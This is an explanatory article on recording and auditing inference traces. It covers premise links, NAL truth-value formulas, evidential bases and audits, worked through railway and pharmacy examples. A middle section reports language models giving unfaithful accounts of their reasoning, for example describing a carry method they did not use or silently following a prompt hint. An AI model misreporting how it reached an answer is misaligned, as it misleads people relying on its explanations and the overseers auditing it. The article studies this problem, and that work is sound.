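# Explaining and auditing AI answers by recording which premises were used

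## Answers, premises and inference traces

An inference trace is a record of how a computer program reached an answer. It lists the statements the program started from and, step by step, what it derived from them. Programs that derive conclusions by stated rules are called reasoners, and they have kept such records since the early days of artificial intelligence. Language models now write text that looks much like these records. Traces are mainly useful for explaining an answer to the person it affects and for letting someone else check it.

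Suppose a railway uses a reasoner to settle compensation claims. Maya has sent one in, and the program has six statements to work with:

1. Maya's train arrived 70 minutes late.
2. If a passenger's train arrives more than an hour late, she has had a major delay.
3. If a passenger has had a major delay, the railway owes her the price of her ticket.
4. If a passenger has had a major delay, the railway owes her the taxi fare home.
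5. Maya paid by card.
6. If a passenger pays by card, the railway emails her a receipt.

These are premises, the statements that reasoning starts from. The query is whatever someone wants settled, in this case whether the railway owes Maya both the ticket price and the taxi fare. To get from premises to an answer the program needs rules of inference, general patterns for deriving one statement from others. The most familiar is modus ponens: from "if A then B" and "A", derive "B". (Statements 2, 3, 4 and 6 are rules too in the everyday sense, since they set out railway policy. To the reasoner they are just more premises.)

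Every time the program applies a rule it gets a conclusion, and it can log the event as a step record. The record holds the premises used and the conclusion, often with the name of the rule. Four records settle Maya's claim:

| Step | Premises used | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | modus ponens | 7. Maya has had a major delay. |
| B | 7, 3 | modus ponens | 8. The railway owes Maya the ticket price. |
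| C | 7, 4 | modus ponens | 9. The railway owes Maya the taxi fare. |
| D | 8, 9 | joining with "and" | 10. The railway owes Maya both. |

Statement 7 is the conclusion of step A and a premise of steps B and C. Links like this connect the four separate records into an inference trace. Statements 5 and 6 don't appear in the trace because no step used them. A good part of the trace's value is that it shows the reader which of the available statements the program used. Some designs also require each step to have exactly two premises, one conclusion, and a number for how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

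The order of the rows in the trace is partly arbitrary. Steps B and C could swap places without changing the reasoning, because only the links from conclusions to the steps that use them matter. A drawing of those links is a directed acyclic graph, which forks at statement 7 and rejoins at statement 10. The arrows run from premises to conclusions, and no path of arrows leads back to its start, so no statement can help to prove itself.

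TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem-proving programs, defines its proof format as a graph of this kind. A proof file must contain the given formulae and each derived formula with pointers to its parents, but naming the rule is optional. One example in the documentation concerns a student called John, who failed, and an unnamed human who got an A. The task is to prove that John has an equal other than himself, given that all humans are created equal. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. It uses the statement that the A student is human in two steps, first to derive "the A student is created equal to John" and again to derive "either the A student is John, or the two are not created equal". Together these imply that the A student is John, which is a contradiction because he would have both an A and an F.

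Language models usually write their reasoning as linear text, so someone has to recover the graph afterwards. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) do this for solutions to maths problems. They link each step to its premises, which they define as a set of earlier steps that are together enough to verify it and are all needed to do so. The links help distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from steps that rely on an earlier error. Suppose Maya's train had arrived only 50 minutes late and the program derived a major delay anyway. Step A would be wrong in itself, while steps B, C and D would still follow from their premises but would have inherited a false one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this inherited kind an accumulation error, and they criticise earlier work for tending to discard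 everything after the first mistake, including steps that didn't depend on it.

The links can be wrong too. An arrow straight from statement 1 to statement 10 would be a shortcut, because the lateness bears on the final answer only through the major delay. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, count such shortcuts as errors. They worry most about points where branches merge, since one misplaced link there can introduce an error into the final answer.

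### Working forward and working backward

A reasoner can search for a derivation in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the given premises, applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to the statements it can use, and repeats until it derives the query or can derive nothing new. For Maya's claim, it would derive the major delay, then the two debts, then the pair. It would probably also derive that the railway emails Maya a receipt, which is true but irrelevant to her claim.

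Backward chaining starts with the query as its goal. To show that the railway owes Maya both sums, the program has to show that it owes her each one. Statements 3 and 4 establish this if she has had a major delay, so the program's next goal is to show that she has. Statement 2 establishes the delay if her train arrived more than an hour late, and statement 1 gives the arrival time, so the program finishes without ever considering the card payment.

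Both searches can end in the same four records. A trace shows the steps that led to the answer and leaves out the rest of the search; TPTP requires a proof to contain only the relevant steps. This keeps the trace short but leaves some users unsatisfied. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount in their survey, *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, that the first expert systems (programs that applied an expert's if-then rules to jobs such as diagnosis) could explain a decision only by showing the rules that led to it. Users got no information about the system's goals or its strategy for solving the problem, and the next generation of systems tried to add it.

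### Rule engines and language models

The railway's program is a rule engine. It matches rules against what is in its store, selects one, executes it and stores the result. People wrote each of these operations, so keeping a trace takes little more than adding a log entry at each step. The operation that produces a conclusion also writes its log entry, so the record is unlikely to differ from the reasoning.

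A language model learns its strategies for answering questions from training on large amounts of data, rather than from instructions written by its developers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations the model performs for every word it writes. The model may also write out its reasoning on the way to an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text often reads like a trace of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one.

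Anthropic researchers examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 instead.

The same researchers also found real intermediate steps. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then connected it to Austin. When the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the answer depended on the intermediate step. But seeing that step required special tools, which captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, understanding what the tools showed took a few hours of human effort. An ordinary reader has only the text. Liu and colleagues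 treat a reasoning graph from a language model as an output to examine, "not the model's hidden reasoning process".

When a problem is too hard to solve in one go, a model may need its written steps much as a person needs scratch paper. The text is then part of the computation, so it shouldn't be dismissed altogether. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this view at some length and accepts that the faithfulness of written reasoning may have to be judged task by task, but its thesis is that such reasoning does not explain an answer without further checks. Earlier research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that at other times the model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on its answer.

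### Three questions to ask of a trace

How far anyone should rely on a trace depends on three questions:

1. Does each step follow from the premises it lists?
2. Does the trace list everything the answer rests on?
3. Did the listed premises produce the answer?

A checker can often tell from the record alone whether the steps follow. TPTP's *Derivation DAGs* describes comparing the given formulae with the input and each derived formula with its parents, and a separate program called GDV does this for proofs in the TPTP format. Maya's step A would fail a strict check, because no statement on the list establishes that 70 minutes is more than an hour, and TPTP requires a proof to record even arithmetic that is accepted without proof. The check doesn't test whether the input is true, so if the station clock was wrong, statement 1 is false but the trace still passes.

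Omissions are harder to catch because every step in the trace can still follow. If the railway's program pays only members of its loyalty scheme, but the trace never mentions membership, a non-member who reads Maya's trace will wrongly expect the same money for the same delay. Barez and colleagues ask for completeness so that readers can use the reasoning to predict what the system will do. They require only the factors that made a critical difference, not every internal computation. Padding is also a fault, and the TPTP rules demand "a genuine effort" to leave out parents that a step did not need.

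A valid derivation does not show that the system used the listed premises to reach its answer. A true statement usually has several sound derivations, and a program can reach its answer one way and print another. The railway's program, for example, might approve every claim under £50 without checking anything else, then assemble steps A to D for the letter. A checker would accept all four steps even though the program had not used them to approve the claim.

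Barez and colleagues give an example with a right triangle whose two short sides measure 5 and 12 cm. A model works out the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, the model may write the same steps, end on 32 and never mention the hint. A checker would catch that wrong sum. But if the hint had given the correct total, the model could have written identical text whether it copied the total or did the addition, and checking the steps would not show which it did.

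*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing those steps. The steps in unfaithful reasoning may look just as plausible. Detecting the bypass generally takes an experiment, such as removing a piece of information and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply this test to language models.

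Traces can also fail in the opposite direction. A model may write that the triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 in the next line and get the right perimeter, even though the steps do not follow. Or a system may reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent about that second case. They concede that a faithful account need not be sound, because the model itself can reason incorrectly, but they also include soundness among the properties they consider jointly necessary. Treating soundness and faithfulness as separate questions avoids this problem.

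### What explanations are for, and what an audit adds

Čyras and colleagues consider what the recipient will do with an explanation. An expert may want to understand how a system works, learn something unexpected from it, confirm that it behaves as it should, or act on the result. A trace is useful for correcting mistakes. If the arrival time is wrong, Maya can see that statement 1 is the one to dispute and that everything else depends on it. A trace is less useful to someone who asks "why not?", because when a program fails to derive a refund, there is no derivation to print.

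In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out that developers and end users want different things from an explanation, and that a simple account may be easy to understand but leave out much of the process. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can make a correct decision and still misdescribe how it did so.

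That misdescription can make it hard for people to contest decisions against them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to heise online's news report *ECJ*, the data the firm disclosed to her certified very good creditworthiness. She could hardly use records that pointed to acceptance to contest the refusal.

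The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that such a firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard, though telling her how much different data would have changed the result might help. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, notes that the duty also covers any discrepancy between the actual profile and the one the firm reported to her.

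The recipient of an explanation still has to take much of it on trust. In an audit, someone other than the system that produced the answer checks it, using the system's records. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows for such outside checking when a firm claims trade secrets. The firm must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A printed trace may be enough for an auditor to recheck the steps. To spot a missing premise, she also needs to know what else the system had available. To learn whether the listed premises mattered, she will usually have to change them and run the system again.

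## The logic of one step: two premises, a conclusion and a confidence

An auditor who rechecks a trace has to recheck its steps, so she needs to know exactly what a step is. A reasoner's designer can specify one as a function, a fixed rule that gives an output for every input:

```
step : (premises, query) → (premise 1, premise 2, conclusion, confidence)
                           or "no answer"
```

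The function picks two of the available premises that together yield an answer to the query. It returns both premises, the conclusion, and a number for how much evidence supports the conclusion. If no pair yields an answer, it returns "no answer".

Take a pharmacy program that screens prescriptions for people with asthma, and give it three simplified premises:

- P1. Propranolol is a kind of beta-blocker.
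- P2. A beta-blocker is a kind of asthma risk.
- P3. An asthma risk is a kind of thing that needs review.

The query is whether propranolol needs review. The function returns "no answer" because no pair of premises is enough to answer it. P1 and P3 have nothing in common, and each of the other pairs supports only an intermediate conclusion. But when the query is narrowed to whether propranolol is an asthma risk, the function returns P1, P2 and the conclusion that propranolol is an asthma risk. The program adds this conclusion to its premises and calls the function again with the original query. This time the function returns the new statement, P3 and the answer. The two successful outputs make up the trace. The program can find the narrower query by working backward from the original one, as it could with Maya's claim.

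*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) defines a step more loosely, as any set of selected statements plus the statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the original context or from an earlier step. The function above keeps that structure but uses exactly two selected statements and adds a confidence.

### Why two premises are enough

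The limit of two comes from term logic, a family of logics that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Every statement in a term logic links a subject term to a predicate term with a copula, a linking phrase such as "is a kind of". *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 1994) describes basic rules that take two statements with a shared term and link their other two terms. P1 and P2 share "beta-blocker", so the conclusion links "propranolol" to "asthma risk". P3 can't be used until that conclusion has been drawn, because before then it shares no term with any statement about propranolol. Combining a chain of ten such statements takes nine steps.

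The restriction makes traces longer, but small steps are easier for a person to check. Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) describe a reasoner built on a logic of this kind in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*. They point out that a shared term also keeps premises and conclusions on related subjects and greatly narrows the search for premises. For example, a program looking for a premise to combine with P3 can ignore every statement that mentions neither asthma risks nor review.

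A few rules take only one premise. Conversion swaps subject and predicate, so "propranolol is a kind of beta-blocker" weakly supports "a beta-blocker is a kind of propranolol". Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, derives the conversion formula by adding a trivially true second premise, "a beta-blocker is a kind of beta-blocker". A record with two premise slots could store conversion the same way. Rules with several conditions need an extra step that joins them with "and", like step D in Maya's trace.

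### Counting evidence

Pei Wang designed Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), a term logic for systems that never have enough knowledge or time to be certain. Such a system can revise anything it has learned from experience. In NAL, S → P means "S is a kind of P", so P1 becomes propranolol → beta-blocker.

Each statement has a truth value made of two numbers, and both come from counts of evidence. For the statement "crow → black thing", a black crow is a piece of positive evidence and a white crow is a piece of negative evidence. General categories count as well. If all black things belong to some wider category, that category supports the statement if crows belong to it too, and counts against it if they don't. Write w⁺ for the amount of positive evidence and w for the total. Then:

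- frequency: f = w⁺ / w
- confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the amount the system will have after k more pieces arrive, where k is a constant, often 1.

*Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) uses crows to show why frequency alone isn't enough. A system that has seen one crow, a black one, and a system that has seen 10,000 crows, all black, both give "crow → black thing" a frequency of 1, but their confidences are 0.5 and 0.9999. Seeing one white crow would cut the first system's frequency to 0.5 and barely change the second's.

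The counts needn't be literal, so they can be fractions. When k is 1, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to nine pieces of evidence, and a person who enters it means that the statement deserves the same trust as one that has been tested nine times. A truth value of (0.9, 0.9) amounts to nine pieces of evidence, 8.1 of them favourable.

Using two numbers also lets the system distinguish "no" from "no answer". Wang builds NAL on a simpler logic that assumes complete knowledge, so a system using that logic answers "no" to any question it can't answer from what it has. NAL drops that assumption. In NAL, "no" is a conclusion with a low frequency and some confidence, which means the system has evidence against the statement. "No answer" means it has found no evidence either way. The difference is important for a pharmacy, because a program that has found no evidence about a drug has not cleared it.

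### The rules and their formulas

Two statements that share a term can form a chain, like P1 and P2, or they can have the same subject or the same predicate. NAL has a rule for each arrangement. In the table, B is the shared term, and the first and second premises have truth values (f₁, c₁) and (f₂, c₂). Where the table gives an amount of evidence w, the confidence is w / (w + k).

| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
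|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A → B | B → C | A → C | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Exemplification | A → B | B → C | C → A | 1 | from w = f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | B → C | B → A | A → C | f₁ | from w = f₂c₁c₂ |
| Abduction | C → B | A → B | A → C | f₂ | from w = f₁c₁c₂ |

Swapping the two premises gives the remaining entries in Wang's table of basic rules. Another group of rules covers similarity statements, which hold in both directions.

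Deduction is reasoning from a general rule to a case. Wang builds the formulas by deciding what should happen when every number is 0 or 1, then replacing "and" with multiplication. A deduced conclusion has full support only if both premises hold and both are well supported, so its confidence is the product of all four numbers, two for each premise.

Induction infers a general rule from cases. Suppose the program has propranolol → asthma risk and propranolol → beta-blocker, both at (1.0, 0.9). It can induce that beta-blockers are an asthma risk, but one drug is weak evidence about a whole class. The amount of evidence is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. Deduction from equally good premises would give a confidence of 0.81.

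Abduction infers a possible relationship from a shared property. From "propranolol is a beta-blocker" and "atenolol is a beta-blocker" it derives that atenolol is a kind of propranolol, again with a confidence of about 0.45. That conclusion is false, but its frequency is 1 because the only evidence considered is favourable. Abduction is useful when a system needs candidate explanations, but a single abductive step is too weak to act on. Exemplification is similarly weak and derives a link in the opposite direction to deduction.

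These weak rules become useful with revision, which merges separate bodies of evidence about the same statement. It adds up the positive evidence from both sources, and likewise the totals. In truth values, the formulas are:

- f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]
- c = [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

The revision formulas add up the evidence from both premises. In Wang's example, one source has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and another has seen four, three of them black, so the combined evidence is 12 black crows out of 14. Revision is the only one of these rules that can raise confidence above that of both premises. If the program found a second drug like propranolol, confidence in the induced claim about beta-blockers would rise from 0.45 to 0.62, and with twelve such drugs it would pass 0.9.

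Programming the rules takes little code. *NARS implementation in MeTTA* (Isaev, 2024) describes a reasoner written in the MeTTa programming language, where each rule is a pattern for two premises and the conclusion that replaces them. The pattern for deduction is `(|- (($a --> $b) $T1) (($b --> $c) $T2))`. When two statements fit it, the program replaces them with `(($a --> $c) (Truth_Deduction $T1 $T2))`, where `Truth_Deduction` computes the two products in the table. The result contains the conclusion and its truth value but not the premises, so a program that keeps a trace has to save the premises before the rule replaces them.

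### The propranolol derivation

Now give the pharmacy's premises some invented truth values. P1 gets (1.0, 0.9), P2 gets (0.9, 0.9) because a few beta-blockers might be safe enough, and P3 gets (1.0, 0.9). The program makes two deductions:

| Step | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | P2 | P4. propranolol → asthma-risk | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
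| 2 | P4 | P3 | P5. propranolol → needs-review | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.590 |

The frequency stays at 0.9, but the confidence falls with every step, and it would fall even if every premise had a frequency of 1. A chain of seven premises, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, gives a conclusion with a confidence of only 0.48. This seems right for evidence that has passed through many steps, but it makes long derivations nearly useless unless the premises are very well supported or the system finds independent evidence for the intermediate conclusions.

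The query selects these conclusions from several possible ones. P1 and P2 also yield asthma-risk → propranolol by exemplification, with a confidence of 0.42. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, note that NAL often applies every available rule and gets several conclusions from a single pair of premises. The function in the specification returns only the conclusion that the query specifies. Without a query, it would have to return a list.

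### What the confidence does and doesn't measure

Confidence reflects how much evidence the system has about a statement, not how likely the statement is to be true. For example, a statement with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.99 has a great deal of evidence against it. A pharmacist would therefore be wrong to read 0.590 as a 59% chance that propranolol needs review.

The confidence indicates how much new evidence could move the frequency. With k at 1, a confidence of 0.590 corresponds to about 1.44 pieces of evidence. One more piece would lower the frequency from 0.9 to 0.53 if unfavourable, or raise it to 0.94 if favourable. The difference between those two values is 0.41, which is exactly 1 minus the confidence.

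Wang also rejects reading confidence as the probability that the frequency is accurate, because that assumes there is a true frequency for the estimate to approach. A system that is always open to new evidence can't tell whether its frequencies will settle, or at what value. This reading also leads to a regress, because a probability about a probability would itself be an estimate and would need a third number for its own accuracy. Confidence avoids the regress because its current value is enough to calculate how one more unit of evidence will change it, for example from 0.590 to 0.709.

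For decisions, NAL combines the two numbers into an expectation, c(f − ½) + ½, a cautious forecast that stays near one half when evidence is scarce. For the propranolol conclusion it is 0.736, which is the figure to use for betting. The expectation depends on k, which Wang treats as a matter of the system's personality. The lecture note *NARS as an AGI* compares a statement that has passed 19 of 20 tests with a rival that has passed all n of its tests. The system should prefer the rival once n reaches seven if k is 1, or ten if k is 2. Two systems with different values of k can therefore rank the same statements differently on the same evidence, and an auditor can't compare their confidences without knowing k.

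A larger problem in practice is that the input numbers may be defaults rather than measurements. Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, gives the default truth value in his system as (1.0, 0.9). In his example, the engine receives "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" and derives "robin → animal" with a confidence of 0.81. That figure is the default confidence, 0.9, multiplied by itself, so it reflects the length of the argument rather than any evidence about birds. The arithmetic in a trace can be correct even when the initial confidences are placeholders, and an auditor needs a record of where those confidences came from to tell whether they are.

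#### A comparison with Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which Ben Goertzel and colleagues developed partly from Wang's ideas, stay closer to probability theory. A PLN statement has a strength, which estimates the probability that the statement is true, and a confidence, which expresses how certain that estimate is (Goertzel, 2024, *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*). PLN also gives each term a probability. In the pharmacy, a probability of 0.1 for the term "asthma-risk" would mean that a tenth of the drugs in stock are asthma risks.

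These extra numbers change the result. PLN's standard formula for deduction from A → B and B → C is:

s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The first part of the formula is the same product that NAL uses. The second part covers cases where A is not B but is still C. If 30% of all drugs in stock need review, some need it for reasons unrelated to asthma, so propranolol might need review even if it is not an asthma risk. In the second step of the derivation, the formula gives 0.922, while NAL gives 0.9.

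That is an improvement only if the pharmacy knows the term probabilities. Goertzel accepts that most of them will have to be inferred and that they vary with context. NAL doesn't need them, which is an advantage for a trace because a NAL step can be rechecked from its two premises and k, whereas the record of a PLN step must also list the term probabilities.

Goertzel finds that when the term probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often agree on the product of strength (or frequency) and confidence. His analysis is partly heuristic, and for NAL he uses an older deduction formula. With that formula, both systems give 0.729 for the first propranolol step. With the formula in Wang's specification, NAL gives 0.656. Goertzel's result is therefore weaker for current NAL, which agrees exactly with the other system on deduction only when the premises have frequencies of 1.

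### The evidential base

The formulas assume that the two premises rest on separate evidence. When they don't, a system can raise its confidence in a statement without any new evidence. Suppose the program has derived P4, that propranolol is an asthma risk. It combines P4 with P1 and induces that beta-blockers are an asthma risk, with a confidence of 0.40. This statement is already stored as P2, so the program merges the two by revision, and P2's confidence rises from 0.900 to 0.906. The added support comes from P2's own consequence, and if the program repeated this loop often enough, P2's confidence would approach 1.

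NAL prevents this with evidential bases. The system numbers every input statement and labels each conclusion with the numbers of all the inputs used to derive it. P1 has the base {1} and P2 has {2}, so P4 has {1, 2}. Before applying a rule, the system compares the bases of the two premises and rejects the pair if they overlap. P4 and P1 share the number 1, so the loop stops at its first step. Brady's engine prints the base with its answer, so the line for "robin → animal" includes `Stamp=[2,1]`, the numbers of the two inputs.

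When two conclusions about the same statement rest on overlapping evidence, the system can't merge them, so it keeps the one with the higher confidence, as Isaev's program does. This is a blunt solution because the system discards everything the weaker conclusion could have added, even if the two share one input and differ in ten others. Wang defends it by arguing that a system with limited resources can't work out how much each piece of evidence contributed. He is probably right, and losing some evidence is safer than counting some of it twice.

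The same limits also lead implementations to cap the length of the list, since a conclusion late in a long chain may rest on thousands of inputs. They interleave the two premises' lists and drop whatever exceeds the cap. Wang acknowledges that the system may then miss an overlap, which he regards as undesirable but unavoidable.

A cap of two, though unrealistically short, shows how a premise can be counted twice. Suppose a second database supplies its own copies of P1 and P3, which the program numbers 6 and 7 and uses with P2 to derive P5 again. The full bases of the two derivations, {1, 2, 3} and {6, 2, 7}, share premise 2, so the system should not merge them. But the cap shortens the interleaved lists to {1, 3} and {6, 7}, which do not overlap, so revision raises the confidence in P5 from 0.590 to 0.743. Merging the duplicate copies of P1 and P3 first, which is legitimate, and then repeating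 the two deductions would give only 0.654. The rest of the gain comes from counting P2 twice.

Caps in real systems are higher and vary widely. *NARS Python* sets the limit at 30 inputs, and a configuration file for another implementation, on the SWI-Prolog site, sets it at 20,000. With a cap of 30, the base of a conclusion derived through many steps may not list every input it rests on. An auditor can recover the full list by following the step records back to the inputs, if the system kept all the records. Doing this for a whole trace, and checking whether a second route leads to the same answer, requires methods that cover more than a single step.

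### What else a record needs

The specification returns two premises, a conclusion and a confidence. It doesn't return the name of the rule, but for the basic rules, the premises and conclusion are enough to identify it. If the premises are A → B and B → C and the conclusion is A → C, the rule was deduction. If the conclusion is C → A, it was exemplification. Every combination of premises and conclusion in the table has only one possible rule, even when Li and colleagues add similarity to it. They still include the rule's name in each step record, which adds little overhead and makes it easy to spot a name that doesn't match its conclusion.

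Outside that table, the name can be indispensable:

- PLN has two formulas for deduction. One assumes that the terms are statistically independent in a certain way, and the other treats them as round regions in a space of features. They take the same premises to the same conclusion and can give different strengths, so nobody can tell from the statements alone which formula the system used.
- In NAL, both revision and choice (the rule for keeping the better of two answers) start from two truth values for one statement and end with one. Only the numbers tell them apart. Revision produces a new truth value, and choice repeats one of the old ones.
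- Higher layers of NAL simplify compound terms as they go, for example by reducing "A and A" to "A". The stored conclusion may then not match the pattern of the rule that produced it.

Even a rule's name may not be enough, because rules change. The deduction formula in Wang's 2001 paper gives the two propranolol steps confidences of 0.81 and 0.729, while the 2010 specification gives 0.729 and 0.590. The difference is greatest when a premise is false. Suppose P2 had a frequency of 0, meaning all the evidence was against beta-blockers being an asthma risk. The 2001 formula would conclude with a confidence of 0.81 that propranolol isn't an asthma risk. The 2010 formula would give that conclusion a confidence of 0, which means it draws no conclusion. An auditor who used the wrong version would reject a correct step or, worse, accept that a drug is not a risk when the current logic doesn't support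 that conclusion. The version of the formulas belongs in the trace, but it only needs to appear once, at the top.

Engines built for yes-or-no logic record steps differently. ontologos is an open-source reasoner for OWL, a standard language for describing classes of things and how they relate. Version 0.9.0 defines a trace as an ordered list of steps, each containing the rule's name, a list of any number of premises, and the conclusion. It has no confidence field, since a statement in OWL either follows or doesn't. Another open-source format, *Enum ProofStep*, adds a field for optional arguments to the rule and gives starting assumptions their own entry, with no premises.

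One function in ontologos nearly matches the signature at the start of this section. It takes the ontology, a finished trace and a query about whether one class falls under another. It returns a shortened trace that ends in the answer, or an error if no step concludes it. The main difference is that it searches steps the engine has already taken rather than deriving new ones.

A format can have a field for premises that the engine can't fill. Logging each step is easy only for whoever controls the code that performs it. According to ontologos' *Explain API Reference*, the reasoner uses its own inference code to produce full traces for EL, a subset of OWL. For two other kinds of ontology, it relies on a separate library that doesn't yet expose a trace, so the inferred steps lack the premises that each rule used.

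### Why the same input can give a different trace

A single NAL step behaves like a function, always returning the same output for the same input. The truth value of the conclusion depends only on the premises, and Wang and colleagues describe an inference routine that stores no information of its own between calls. Anyone who has the two premises and the formula will get 0.729 every time.

The same isn't true of the engine that selects which premises to combine. The web text *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that a function from input to output is the wrong description for an adaptive system, because the system's past experience affects how it handles each situation. Wang writes in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* that this way of working gains flexibility "at the cost of predictability".

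OpenNARS is unpredictable because it keeps its statements and tasks in containers of fixed size and draws from them at random, with better odds for items of higher priority. The priorities change as it works, and when a container is full, it drops the item with the lowest priority. If the pharmacy's engine had been working on other drugs all morning, P3 might have sunk in priority or been dropped, and the query about propranolol would get "no answer" even though the engine had once received everything it needed. "No answer" from such an engine means only that it hasn't found one yet.

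Isaev's program takes the event with the highest priority at each cycle rather than choosing at random, but it limits its focus of attention to 100 items, so what it can combine still depends on what came before. It also discounts old information. Before using a stored belief together with an event, it divides the belief's confidence by the number of cycles between them. For example, a belief with a confidence of 0.9 enters a step at 0.18 if the gap is five cycles. The record has to contain the value the step used, because listing the stored 0.9 would make a correct step look like an arithmetic mistake.

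The order of steps can even change the confidence of the answer. Suppose P3 had a frequency of 0.8, because a fifth of asthma risks are too minor to need review. If the engine combines P1 with P2 and then adds P3, as before, the final conclusion has a confidence of 0.472. If it combines P2 with P3 and then adds P1, the confidence is 0.378, although the rule, the three inputs and the resulting frequency of 0.72 are the same. The two conclusions have the same evidential base, so the engine can't merge them and keeps the more confident one. If it finds the weaker one first, it may report 0.378 and later replace it with 0.472. According to an example file for a NARS implementation on the SWI-Prolog site, the order in which the system evaluates candidate answers depends heavily on context, and it may report several answers to one question as it finds better ones.

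Brady ran 12 programs through an engine, each written once in his own language and once in the engine's usual notation, and the two versions of each program gave byte-for-byte identical output. This shows that an engine of this type can reproduce a short run when it starts from matched inputs. He was testing his translator, so the result is weak evidence about a large engine after months of use.

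An honest signature for the whole engine would include its state:

```
run : (premises, query, state) → (trace or "no answer", new state)
```

The state includes everything that affects which steps the engine chooses: the contents of memory and their priorities, the current cycle, and the seed of any random number generator. The timing of inputs also matters, because new statements can arrive while the engine is working. Saving all this for every answer could take far more storage than the traces.

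An auditor can do much of her work without the engine's saved state. To check that propranolol → needs-review follows at 0.590, she needs only the two step records and the formulas. She needs the state to find out why the engine used these premises and not others, for instance why it did not use a statement in its memory that a patient had taken propranolol for years without trouble. The state also helps her test the effect of removing a premise. If she deletes P2, runs the engine again and gets a different answer, the cause may be the deletion or a different draw from memory. Restoring the saved state before each run rules out the second cause. If nobody saved the state, she can run the engine many times with P2 and many times without it, and compare how often each answer comes up.

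## What can be worked out from a whole trace

An auditor who has every step record can answer many questions about what a premise contributed without rerunning the engine. Logicians, database researchers and builders of early AI systems have all developed methods for this, often using different names for the same thing.

### Why checking is easier than searching

Suppose the pharmacy's program holds 10,000 statements. These form almost 50 million pairs, and the program may try many of them before it finds the two steps that lead from propranolol to a review. The auditor only has to check those two steps. For each one, she looks up the premises, matches them to the rule and redoes the arithmetic.

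*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a way of retrieving facts for language models in which every inferred fact comes with its derivation. (This is Xingting Wang, not the designer of NAL.) If each rule takes a fixed number of premises, checking a derivation takes time proportional to its length, plus the time to look up the sources of the given premises. Finding the derivation can take far longer. The paper compares its method to proof-carrying code, where a computer accepts a program only after checking an attached proof that the program obeys some policy.

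Nobody has to trust the component that did the searching. In Wang and Wu's design, a learned model may guide the search, but a statement is certified only if it appears in an admitted source or follows by a valid derivation. They prove that replacing every learned component leaves this criterion unchanged, though it can change which certified facts the system finds.

Their result is about derivations written out as trees, which have to repeat any branch they use twice. Maya's four records become five steps, because statement 7 supports two later conclusions. If each of 20 steps uses the previous conclusion twice, the 20 records unfold into a tree of more than a million steps. A checker should therefore follow the links between records and check each record once.

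Revision is the one NAL rule that the auditor can't check from a single step, because she also needs the evidential bases of the two conclusions it merged.

### Two routes to the same answer

The pharmacy also keeps a list of drugs that a pharmacist must always review. This adds two premises, both with a truth value of (1.0, 0.9):

- L1. propranolol → review-list
- L2. review-list → needs-review

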